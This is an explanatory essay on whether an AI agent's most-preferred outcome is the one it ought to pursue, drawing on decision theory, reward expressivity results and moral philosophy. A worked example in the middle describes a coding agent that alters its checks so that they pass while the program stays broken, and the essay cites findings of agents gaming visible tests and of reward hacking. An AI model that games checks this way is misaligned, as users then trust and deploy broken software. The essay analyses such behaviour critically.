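# Whether an AI agent's most-preferred outcome can serve as the outcome it ought to pursue

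## What do "most preferred" and "ought to pursue" mean?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Programs that play games, steer robots or write software are agents, and so are people. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists often describe an agent by how it ranks the outcomes it could bring about, and they expect it to pursue the one it ranks highest. It is a further step to conclude that the agent ought to pursue that outcome. Anyone who trains an AI system on people's preferences, and then treats what the system has learned as the right objective for it, relies on something like that step. Whether the step is sound depends on what "prefer" and "ought" mean, and each word has several senses that are easy to confuse.

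### Outcomes, preferences and rewards

An outcome is a result that an agent might bring about, typically a state of affairs, such as a cooked dinner or a repaired program. An attainable outcome is one that the agent can bring about through some available course of action, and the most-preferred outcome is the attainable outcome that the agent ranks highest. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who is planning her Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, and then to watch a movie at home. If John is away for the weekend, so she can't visit him, her most-preferred outcome is visiting her parents, even though she would rather see John.

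The ranking consists of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is comparative, so A can prefer X to Y without thinking much of either. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, whereas "X is better than Y" can be a claim that holds regardless of who is judging. Logicians write both relations as X ≻ Y because they seem to obey the same structural rules. This shared notation makes it easy to mistake a report of what someone prefers for a finding about what is better.

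With X ≽ Y for "X ranks at least as high as Y", the most-preferred members of a set B of attainable outcomes are

{X in B : X ≽ Y for every Y in B}.

Two outcomes may tie for the top, or there may be no top if the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or has no view on some of the pairs. When the ranking has no such gaps or inconsistencies, a utility function u can usually represent it by assigning numbers to outcomes so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. Alice's three options could be numbered 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 20 and 1, because a bare ranking fixes only the order. A utility function that also covers gambles, such as an even chance of finding John at home, has to carry more information than the order, but it is still derived from the agent's preferences.

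A utility function represents preferences that an agent already has, whereas designers write a reward function, or learn it from data, to shape an agent. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, the reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses a version of the video game Pac-Man with a reward of 10 for eating a dot and −500 for running into a dangerous ghost. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. A policy for this game might include turning back when a ghost blocks the corridor. Whether the trained agent prefers what the reward function scores highly is an empirical question.

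An agent's stated preference is what it says it prefers, and its revealed preference is what its choices show it prefers. The two can conflict, as when someone says she prefers fruit but always buys crisps. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. Most earlier studies had asked models what they would prefer, and their answers had no consequences. This study gave twenty leading models from ten providers a choice of tasks and made them carry out the tasks they chose.

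Some philosophers would object that machines have no preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views on this. On the mentalist view, preferences are states of mind, which machines lack, though a machine may still behave in ways that a ranking describes. On the functionalist view, preferences are whatever plays the right part in evaluating options and motivating action, so a machine could have them. For this report, it is enough to say that a system has preferences if a ranking describes its choices well. But if a preference is only a pattern in behaviour, it is hard to see why that pattern should have any authority over how the system ought to behave.

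### Four senses of "ought"

"Ought" can be instrumental, prudential, moral, or based on a role. The instrumental "ought" concerns only what serves the agent's own ends. In this sense, a burglar who wants to stay out of prison ought to wear gloves, and saying so doesn't endorse burglary. The prudential "ought" concerns what is good for the agent, whatever the agent wants, so a smoker ought to stop even if their strongest wish is for another cigarette. Morally, a driver ought to stop for an injured stranger even if it will take up her evening. A role also creates requirements, such as a court interpreter's duty to render a witness's lie faithfully. An AI agent's role comes mostly from its designers and the people who give it work.

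These senses can conflict over a single act. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that an action may be right legally and prudentially and still be morally wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of theft, which may well be in my interest although I have no right to steal. Gabriel adds that framing an innocent person could serve a whole society's interest by averting violence and still be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether there is an all-things-considered "ought" that settles such conflicts. It is safer to treat "the agent ought to pursue X" as incomplete until we name a standard, meaning whatever fixes what the agent ought to pursue, such as morality, the user's good or the duties of a role.

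The prudential sense is hard to apply to machines because it presupposes that things can go well or badly for them. *AI Revealed Preferences* mentions the possibility that models' preferences could ground claims about their welfare, but such claims would need a separate argument. The instrumental, moral and role senses apply whether or not machines have welfare.

A second distinction is between evaluative words, such as "good", "bad" and "better", and deontic words, such as "right", "wrong", "required" and "ought". The survey *value theory* (2014) explains the difference by what the words apply to. States of affairs, such as someone's being in pain, are good or bad. Actions, such as keeping a promise, are right or wrong, and a state of affairs cannot be either, because it is not an action. Strictly, then, no outcome is "right", though pursuing it may be. Goodness also comes in degrees, with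 a neutral point between good and bad, while on the standard account that Knoks and Slavkovik present, an action is either right or wrong.

An agent's ranking of outcomes does not by itself establish what the agent ought to do. Classical consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) states it, connects outcomes to obligation by holding that an agent ought always to do whichever available action would make things best. Many philosophers reject this, often because it seems to require committing a murder whenever doing so would prevent two others. Even if it is true, the theory concerns the best outcome, and a consequentialist can think an agent's ranking is badly wrong about which outcome that is. Getting from "most preferred" to "ought" takes a further premise, that the agent ranks the best outcome first.

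### The identity claim

The identity claim is that an agent's most-preferred outcome is the outcome it ought to pursue. This claim has two versions, which differ in strength. One is a definition, on which "what the agent ought to pursue" just means what the agent prefers most. The other is a factual claim that the two are distinct but reliably coincide, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does with the temperature.

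One coherent description of an agent that most prefers what it ought not to pursue is enough to refute the definition, even if no such agent has ever existed. A few counterexamples don't refute the factual claim that what agents most prefer matches what they ought to pursue. A critic of that claim has to show that the match fails often or in the situations that matter, and a defender has to name some process, such as upbringing or training, that keeps preferences in line with the standard.

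The definition is nearly true if "ought" is meant instrumentally, because the agent's ends are just what the ranking records. Knoks and Slavkovik show how naturally reinforcement learning supplies this kind of "ought". For illustration, they treat the reward function as the agent's self-interest. An action is then right for the agent if it belongs to the optimal policy, the one with the largest expected total reward, even if that particular step has a negative reward. They add that morality is a separate domain, and that what the agent ought to do in its own interest may be exactly what it morally ought not to do. What an agent instrumentally ought to do therefore doesn't by itself settle what it morally ought to do. The general form of this difficulty is the gap between "is" and "ought" that philosophers trace to David Hume.

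"Most preferred" can refer to the AI's own preferences or to those of the humans it learns from. *AI Revealed Preferences* studies the AI's own and reports, for instance, that models prefer explaining concepts and troubleshooting to other kinds of question. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) studies human preferences. Its subjects made choices and also wrote a prompt, so that an AI agent could be guided by either, and then picked which of two agents should decide for them. They often misjudged which agent served them better. This finding is about how well people convey what they want and doesn't show whether what they want is worth pursuing.

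Writers on AI conflate these readings fairly easily, because a system trained on human preferences is supposed to end up sharing them. If it does, the AI's most-preferred outcome is also the human's, but whether either of them ought to pursue it is still an open question. And if the human's most-preferred outcome is fit to pursue, the AI's is too only if the training worked. An argument for the identity claim about AI systems that relies on human preferences therefore needs separate evidence that the AI shares those preferences and that the human's most-preferred outcome is fit to pursue.

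### A coding agent with a deadline

In this example, a user asks a coding agent to repair one fault in a program that has several. The agent must also make the program pass its checks, the automated tests it has to satisfy before anyone uses it. There are four outcomes to compare: the agent repairs every fault, which it doesn't have time to do; it repairs the fault the user named; it honestly reports that it failed; or it alters the checks so that they pass, leaving the program as broken as before. The rewards below are assumed for the example and already include a deduction for effort.

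| Outcome | Attainable in the time? | Reward | Place by the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair every fault | No | 10 | 1st |
| Alter the checks so that they pass | Yes | 9 | 4th |
| Repair the requested fault | Yes | 7 | 2nd |
| Report failure | Yes | 0 | 3rd |

The standard here is the agent's role, meaning what it owes the user who set the task. By this standard, an honest report of failure is better than altered checks, because a user who hears of a failure can do something about it, while a user with falsified checks will put a broken program into service and trust it. Suppose for now that the agent's preferences follow the reward exactly. It then most prefers to alter the checks, which is the worst of the four outcomes by the standard of its role. The agent ought to alter the checks in the instrumental sense of "ought", but its role requires it to carry out the requested repair. These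 claims don't contradict each other because they use different senses of "ought".

The case is plausible. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found coding agents that passed every test they could see but did worse on hidden tests of the same features.

The reward function in the example gives its highest number to the outcome that the standard also ranks first, and it orders four of the six pairs of outcomes as the standard does. The two pairs it misorders both involve the altered checks. With a longer deadline, the agent would repair every fault, and its most-preferred outcome would be the right one to pursue. If the user locked the files that contain the checks, the agent would make only the requested repair, and its most-preferred attainable outcome would again be the one it ought to pursue. Someone who tested the agent only under those conditions could reasonably conclude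 that the identity claim was reliable in fact. Across these cases, the agent's preferences stay the same and only the set of attainable outcomes changes.

For the same reason, a more skilful agent is not automatically a better one. An agent that couldn't work out how to edit the checks would have carried out the requested repair. A somewhat more skilful one edits them instead, and a very fast one might repair everything. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make the general point in *Alignment via Generalization* that AI systems can get better at achieving the goals people give them without getting better at doing what people actually want.

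Three links connect the standard to what the agent does, and each can fail. In the example as described, the link from standard to reward fails because the reward function scores passing checks as an end, when it is only a means to a working program. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple case in which even a slight confusion of means and ends makes an agent perform poorly when measured by the true reward.

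The link from reward to the trained agent's preferences can also fail. Training favours policies that earned high reward, and many different preferences could have led to such policies. If the files had been locked throughout training, the agent might have come to care about repairs, or about passing checks by any means, and its record would look the same in both cases. This failure can even be lucky, because an agent that came to care about repairs would behave well despite the faulty reward.

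An agent's actions may also fail to match its preferences. An agent that prefers the requested repair may still edit the checks because it wrongly believes that they are out of date and that correcting them is part of the job. The mismatch can be a good thing. In one version of Alice's Saturday, John is at home but the law bars visitors. Alice would still rather see him, but she does not knowingly do what is forbidden, so she goes to her parents. A coding agent under a firm rule against touching the checks could likewise prefer to edit them but leave them alone.

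Researchers have names for parts of this chain. *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a common division into outer alignment, whether the specified objective captures what people want, and inner alignment, whether the trained system pursues that objective. A DeepMind scheme, which Analytics India Magazine summarises, uses the terms wishes, blueprint and behaviour. It has no stage for the agent's preferences between blueprint and behaviour, so it does not separate an agent that prefers the wrong outcome from one that prefers the right outcome but fails to achieve it. The user who finds the altered checks next morning cannot separate them either, because the files would look alike. A better reward function might help with the first agent, but the second needs better information about the checks.

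## Does the theory of rational choice say which outcome is right?

The best formal support for the identity claim comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of how agents choose between options with uncertain results, but mathematicians have proved much less than the argument for the claim requires. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions of consistency chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a single numerical scale. The argument adds that a rational agent meets these conditions and does what it ought to do, and concludes that whatever ranks highest on its scale is what it ought to pursue. Some computer scientists have made a companion claim about AI, that a reward function can express any goal. If so, it might seem that an AI agent that maximises its reward is doing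 everything it ought to do. Here too, the proven results are much weaker than the argument needs.

### Four axioms and the scale they produce

The theorem is about preferences among gambles, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and A ~ B for indifference, which means that A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions, or axioms, in roughly this form:

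- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent has a view on every pair, even if the view is indifference.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same chance of C into both options doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. There is a break-even gamble between the best and the worst of the three.

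The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and such that the utility of a gamble is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

u(pA + (1 − p)C) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C).

Alice's options for Saturday show where the numbers come from. We give her favourite, visiting John, a utility of 1, and her least favourite, the movie at home, a utility of 0. We then ask her what chance of seeing John, with the movie otherwise, would be just as good as a certain visit to her parents. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 60%, the visit to her parents has a utility of 0.6. Independence lets us replace that visit with its equivalent gamble wherever it appears. Any gamble over the three outcomes is therefore equivalent to some chance of seeing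 John, with the movie otherwise, and Alice prefers whichever gamble gives her the larger chance.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any b and any positive a, and no other utility function does. Mathematicians say that u is "unique up to positive affine transformation". Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a familiar example of such a transformation. If a = 100 and b = −50, Alice's utilities become 50, 10 and −50. The movie's utility is now negative, but her preferences haven't changed. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value such as 4.3 means nothing by itself, and that two utility functions mean the same thing when they represent the same preferences. So we can't infer from an outcome's utility how good the outcome is, or even whether it is good.

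### The opposite agent is just as rational

If an agent satisfies the axioms, so does an opposite agent that ranks every pair of gambles the other way round. The opposite can compare every pair because the original can. If the opposite ranks A over B and B over C, the original ranks C over B and B over A. The original therefore ranks C over A, so the opposite ranks A over C, as transitivity requires. Mixing the same chance of C into both sides of a comparison doesn't change the original's ranking, so it doesn't change the opposite's either. Break-even gambles are also the same for both agents, because reversing a ranking doesn't affect indifference.

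The opposite agent, which most wants whatever the original agent least wants, has the utility function −u. Because a must be positive, −u represents different preferences from u. The theorem applies equally to both agents.

We can assign any numbers to the outcomes, rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers, and get preferences that satisfy all four axioms. The coding agent could alter the checks, repair the requested fault or report failure, for rewards of 9, 7 and 0. It alters the checks if its utilities match those rewards, reports failure if they are −9, −7 and 0, and carries out the repair if they are 0, 2 and 1, which follow the standard of its role. All three versions of the agent maximise expected utility, and the axioms do not determine which one we should employ.

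Defenders of the identity claim could accept all this and still hold that each agent ought to pursue its own most-preferred outcome, but they would again be using "ought" only in the instrumental sense.

The axioms do rule out some combinations of preferences, such as preferring altering to repairing, repairing to reporting, and reporting to altering. But an agent with these preferences can become consistent by giving up any one of the three, and the axioms don't determine which one it should give up. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the general point that expected utility theory leaves open which preferences are acceptable. They take this as one reason to look instead to norms suited to an AI system's role.

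### Must a rational agent rank everything?

We have assumed so far that rational agents satisfy the axioms. Many philosophers doubt this, and completeness is an obvious axiom to question. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it in 1962. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) defends a more recent argument against completeness by the philosopher Ruth Chang.

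Chang gives the example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet when only the taste matters. Suppose the chooser has tried both and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, a small improvement to one should make it tastier than the other. Whipped cream does make the pie tastier, yet the chooser may still not find pie with cream tastier than sorbet. So the original pie and the sorbet weren't equal, even though neither was better. Chang says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

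No utility function can represent the chooser's position. If neither version of the pie is better or worse than the sorbet, both must have the same utility as the sorbet, because two numbers are equal when neither is greater. The two versions must then have the same utility as each other, but the version with cream has to have more.

One reply is that the chooser does rank the desserts but doesn't know what the ranking is. Chang answers that people have authority over how things taste to them, so someone who has just tried both isn't missing any information. This is fairly convincing for desserts, but less so for a choice between careers, where ignorance about how things will turn out might explain all of the difficulty.

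There is also a practical argument for completeness, but it doesn't show that rational agents need complete preferences. Someone who finds pie and sorbet on a par might swap pie with cream for sorbet, and then the sorbet for plain pie, ending up with something worse than they started with. A complete and transitive ranking prevents this, but so does never accepting anything worse than what one has already given up, and an agent can do that without ranking pie against sorbet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and claim that rational agents need not maximise expected utility at all. They think designers could build tool-like AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any overall utility function.

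If Chang is right, the identity claim has a problem even before we ask what the standard is, because the dessert menu has no most-preferred outcome. Pie with cream is better than plain pie, but it is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the sorbet. The chooser has to commit to one, and Chang thinks that committing can itself create a reason to choose it. Goodman applies this to machine learning, where training needs an objective function that returns a single number. Rival definitions of fairness may be on a par in the same way, and Goodman argues that people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it. A designer would then be wrong to treat the resulting number as a discovery about what is fair, because it depends on which definition people chose.

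### Reward as the measure of every goal

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's outcomes arrive all at once, whereas AI agents mostly act step by step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton extended the idea to this setting with his reward hypothesis, the claim that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward (a single number at each step).

Researchers usually make this precise with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected total from the starting state:

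V = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …].

The reward function is Markov if, as here, it depends only on the current step and not on how the agent got there.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning of this kind follows the logic of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure, net of pain. Utilitarians treat pleasure as the signal of what is good and choose the act that is expected to produce the most of it, and a reinforcement learning agent does the same with reward. If the likeness were complete, the agent would have a built-in ethics, and its most-preferred outcome would be right according to that ethics.

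A reward-maximising agent resembles a utilitarian in that both maximise something. But utilitarians also argue that everyone's happiness is what is worth maximising, whereas a reward function may simply count the dots eaten in a game of Pac-Man. Roff recognises that the design of the reward determines which values an agent serves. She offers the comparison as a warning, arguing that the old objections to utilitarianism return as safety problems such as reward hacking, where an agent collects high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of giving it. She suggests constraining what the agent may do.

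### A task that no Markov reward can express

Is Sutton's hypothesis true? Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approached this by asking separately what a task is and how a designer might convey it to a learning agent. Reward, on their account, is a means of conveying a task. The task itself can take any of three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
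- a partial ordering of policies, which might sort them into great, good and bad;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions, as in "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point within twenty".

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest value from the starting state. It expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that order. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these ways of defining a task, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward function expresses.

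Their central example needs only two states and two actions. A cleaning robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a bathroom can illustrate it. The robot carries a red cloth and a blue cloth, and hygiene requires a different cloth in each room. k(red) is the reward for using the red cloth in the kitchen, b(blue) is the reward for using the blue cloth in the bathroom, and so on. The robot starts in the kitchen.

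| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Reward for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | k(red) + γb(blue) |
| Blue | Red | Yes | k(blue) + γb(red) |
| Red | Red | No | k(red) + γb(red) |
| Blue | Blue | No | k(blue) + γb(blue) |

Every later round repeats the same sum with a further discount, so the policy that earns the most in one round is the best overall. The two acceptable rows have the same total as the two unacceptable rows, because each pair contains the same four terms. If both acceptable policies are optimal and earn M per round, the unacceptable policies earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M and is also optimal. Because the totals are equal, no choice of rewards can place both acceptable policies even slightly above both unacceptable ones. The reward function scores each room separately, so if either cloth is optimal in each room,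 the robot loses no reward by choosing an unacceptable combination.

A designer could pick one of the acceptable policies and reward that, but the reward function may then rank the other policies badly. If the robot gets 1 for red in the kitchen, 1 for blue in the bathroom and nothing otherwise, the optimal policy is perfectly hygienic. But blue in the kitchen and red in the bathroom is just as hygienic, and it scores zero, below both of the unhygienic policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that rewarding one policy always works when the task is to follow one fixed, non-random policy. They don't think this is enough, because training seldom finds the optimal policy in complicated environments, so the reward function also has to rank the imperfect policies well.

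Abel and colleagues also checked whether such tasks are rare. They generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the proportion of these grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact proportions don't matter much, because random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people care about. The test for whether a set can be expressed is more useful, because it runs efficiently and either constructs a suitable reward function or establishes that there isn't one. A reward function that works in one environment may still fail in another, since some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments separately but not by a single reward function in all of them.

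### When one reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition that the robot's task violates. They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles on histories. To the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms they add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the gamble A with the step t placed in front of it. The axiom requires that, for every step t and all gambles A and B,

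[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A.

This is easier to follow in terms of utilities, where it amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

An earlier step may shrink or eliminate the difference between two continuations, but it may not reverse it. The robot's task requires a reversal, because the better cloth for the bathroom is blue if the robot used red in the kitchen and red if it used blue.

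Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount γ represent them, meaning that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. Given their assumptions about how preferences over histories carry over to policies, the result settles which goals the reward hypothesis holds for. Later work has mostly built on it. For instance, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the result on its own terms and argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different way from the one Sutton's hypothesis was meant to capture.

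It is hard to see whether a practical task satisfies the fifth axiom, so Skalse and Abate worked out the consequences for three families of task that designers might well want.

Some tasks have several objectives, each of which could have its own reward function. A taxi, for example, should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ordering of policies only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. A weighted sum can't express the goal of making the lowest of the three scores as high as possible, or of giving safety absolute priority, except in degenerate cases where only one of the rewards matters anyway. They note that their result resembles one from 1955, when the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

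Caution about risk is harder to express with rewards than with utilities. Someone might sensibly prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can represent this preference by making utility the square root of the amount, so that the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent receives rewards one step at a time, and the square root would have to apply to their total. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov reward functions rank all possible trajectories alike, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then the totals from one are a positive affine transformation of the totals from the other. Neither the square root nor any of the other standard formulas for caution is such a transformation. Whether a cautious agent should take a gamble can depend on what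 it has already earned, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account.

Skalse and Abate call their remaining family modal tasks, because they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "Always be able to return to where you started", which an agent can obey without ever going back. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise those. But no ordinary reward function works in every environment, unless the modal part of the instruction makes no difference. Such an instruction is most useful when the designer doesn't know the environment well enough to list those states, for example when a robot moves from a simulation to the real world.

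### Memory, priorities and constraints

One way around these limits is to let the reward depend on the whole history. The four original axioms are then sufficient, and the reward for a step is the utility it adds, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is the history h followed by the step t. Computing this reward requires memory of the history. Bowling and colleagues warn that this may be impossible for any agent or observer with limited resources, and the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning from them becomes very hard. The cleaning robot needs to remember only which cloth it used last, and the designer can reward it for changing cloths. But the designer must already understand the hygiene rule to know that the last cloth is the part of the history that matters.

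Designers can also keep several rewards and rank them by priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended the theorems in this direction. They build on a result that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, utilities become lists of numbers that we compare the way a dictionary orders words, going on to the next entry only when the earlier ones are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues propose an axiom that makes two entries enough. Let o† be a disaster. Then for all gambles p and q over safe outcomes, and any probability ε above zero, however small,

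εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

An agent that satisfies this "Safety First" axiom compares options by their probability of avoiding disaster, and considers ordinary utility only to break ties. Much of the standard theory still holds, including the result that, under mild conditions, one fixed, non-random policy is optimal from every starting state.

The drawback is that the agent won't accept even a tiny increase in the risk of disaster, whatever the other benefits. Suppose that altering the checks counts as the disaster for our coding agent, and that attempting the repair carries a one-in-a-billion risk of altering them by accident. The agent will report failure without attempting the repair. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, that such cases may be uncommon, and that the objectives remain difficult to optimise.

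Constraints, which Roff favours, are a little more flexible. The agent maximises one reward on condition that another stays above a threshold on average. But Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity, sometimes with odd results. Suppose that a taxi must have an average safety score of at least 0. A fast route earns 12 with a safety score of −1, an ordinary route earns 5 with a score of 0, and a slow route earns nothing with a score of +1. The ordinary route is better than the fast one because the fast one falls below the threshold. But if the taxi takes the slow route half the time, combining it with the fast route earns an average of 6 and just meets the threshold, while combining it with the ordinary route earns only 2.5. The preference has reversed, which violates independence. The best policy is to toss a coin between the fast and slow routes,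 even though the slow trips do not make passengers on the fast route any safer.

Researchers have designed algorithms for several of these richer kinds of task, so reinforcement learning can handle some goals that don't fit a Markov reward. Abel and Ho list other languages for goals, including temporal logic, which can specify the order of events, and programs that compute rewards. They also cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Many of these languages can express goals that a Markov reward can't, though some make it harder to compute what the agent should do.

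### Expressing a standard and choosing one

Even if the search for a better language succeeds and designers can express any standard they like, they will still need to know which standard to express. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it stands for to the sentence's meaning. Their comparison also shows where the theory stops. A reward function can express preferences clearly even when they are the wrong ones, just as a clear, grammatical sentence can be false.

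Bowling and colleagues discuss "objective goals", but they mean the preferences of an agent's designer, not the agent's own. Designers' preferences can be as bad as anyone's. The five axioms also allow an agent with the opposite preferences. If r(t) + γ(t)u(h) represents some preferences over histories, then −r(t) − γ(t)u(h) represents the reverse preferences, with the same discount.

Suppose, in the cleaning robot example, that the firm's accountant wants the robot to use one cloth for both rooms to save on laundry. The acceptable policies are now the two that were unacceptable before. No Markov reward can express this task either, because the same four terms add up to the same total, and the same small memory solves the problem. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer the hygienic robot to the thrifty one. To choose between them, the firm would have to know something about bacteria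 and care whether its customers fall ill.

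## Can the outcome an agent most desires differ from the one it ought to desire?

The cleaning firm has a reason to buy the hygienic robot if it cares whether its customers fall ill. Many philosophers think it would have no reason to buy it if it didn't care, because they hold that all reasons for acting come from what the agent wants or cares about. This view, called subjectivism about reasons, seems to support the identity claim in a way that the axioms of rational choice couldn't. If only an agent's desires give it reasons, it is hard to see what could make its most-preferred outcome the wrong one to pursue.

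### Reasons that come from desires

Subjectivists usually trace their view to Hume, who thought that reasoning deals only with truth and falsity. A desire can't be false, so reasoning can't show that it is mistaken. Hume added that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes the simplest theory in this tradition, the Instrumental Theory, on which an agent can be criticised for its choice of means but never for its ends.

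The philosopher Bernard Williams gave subjectivism an influential modern form in 1979. On his account, people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about, which includes their loyalties and projects as well as their desires. Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) gives a simple example. There will be dancing at a party tonight. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Their desires explain why the same fact counts in opposite directions.

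Much of subjectivism's appeal is that cases like this are common. It also explains how reasons can move people to act, since they already have the motive. And it doesn't need mysterious facts such as objective values, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought would be too "queer" to be part of the universe if they existed. Subjectivism also has a political appeal. *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) argues that Williams's account of reasons is the philosophical basis of his liberalism.

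Even Parfit, who rejects subjectivism, accepts something like it for simple likes and dislikes. He loves cold showers, while other people hate them. Many people can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. None of them is making a mistake. When someone chooses a shower or an ice cream, the right choice may just be the one they like best.

Subjectivism still doesn't by itself imply the identity claim. Hume denied that the man who would let the world end has a preference contrary to reason, but he didn't conclude that the man ought to let it end. Hume's moral theory rests on the sentiments people feel when they consider someone's character impartially, and people would hardly approve of this man.

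### From "desired" to "desirable"

Hume is also the source of the best-known obstacle to the identity claim. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he observed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and slide, without explanation, into statements about what ought to be. With Alice, whose friend John is away, the slide looks like this:

1. Of the outcomes she can bring about, Alice most prefers visiting her parents.
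2. So Alice ought to visit her parents.

Statement 2 doesn't follow from statement 1 alone. It would follow if we added the identity claim, that everyone ought to pursue what they most prefer. Someone who treats the identity claim as a definition will answer that no added premise is needed, because the two statements mean the same thing. So Hume's observation doesn't refute the identity claim, but it does mean that the claim's defenders have to argue for it.

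John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) seems to offer an argument for inferring what is desirable from what people desire. Mill wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he argued, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He used this to argue that happiness is desirable.

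G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) made famous the standard objection to inferring that something is desirable from the fact that people desire it. "Desirable" means that a thing deserves to be desired, much as "detestable" means that it deserves to be hated, whereas "visible" means only that people can see it. Many people desire revenge, but this doesn't show that revenge deserves to be desired.

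Mill has a better defence than this objection suggests. He said that questions about ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense, and he called desire "evidence". On a charitable reading, he thought we learn about value from desire roughly as we learn about objects from sight, which we have to start from even though it can be wrong. If people who have tried both friendship and solitude want friendship, that is some reason to think friendship worth wanting. But on this reading Mill supports only the factual version of the identity claim, and he leaves it hard to test. We can check what we see by measuring it, but if desire is the only evidence of what is desirable, we can check a doubtful desire only against other desires.

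### Moore's open question

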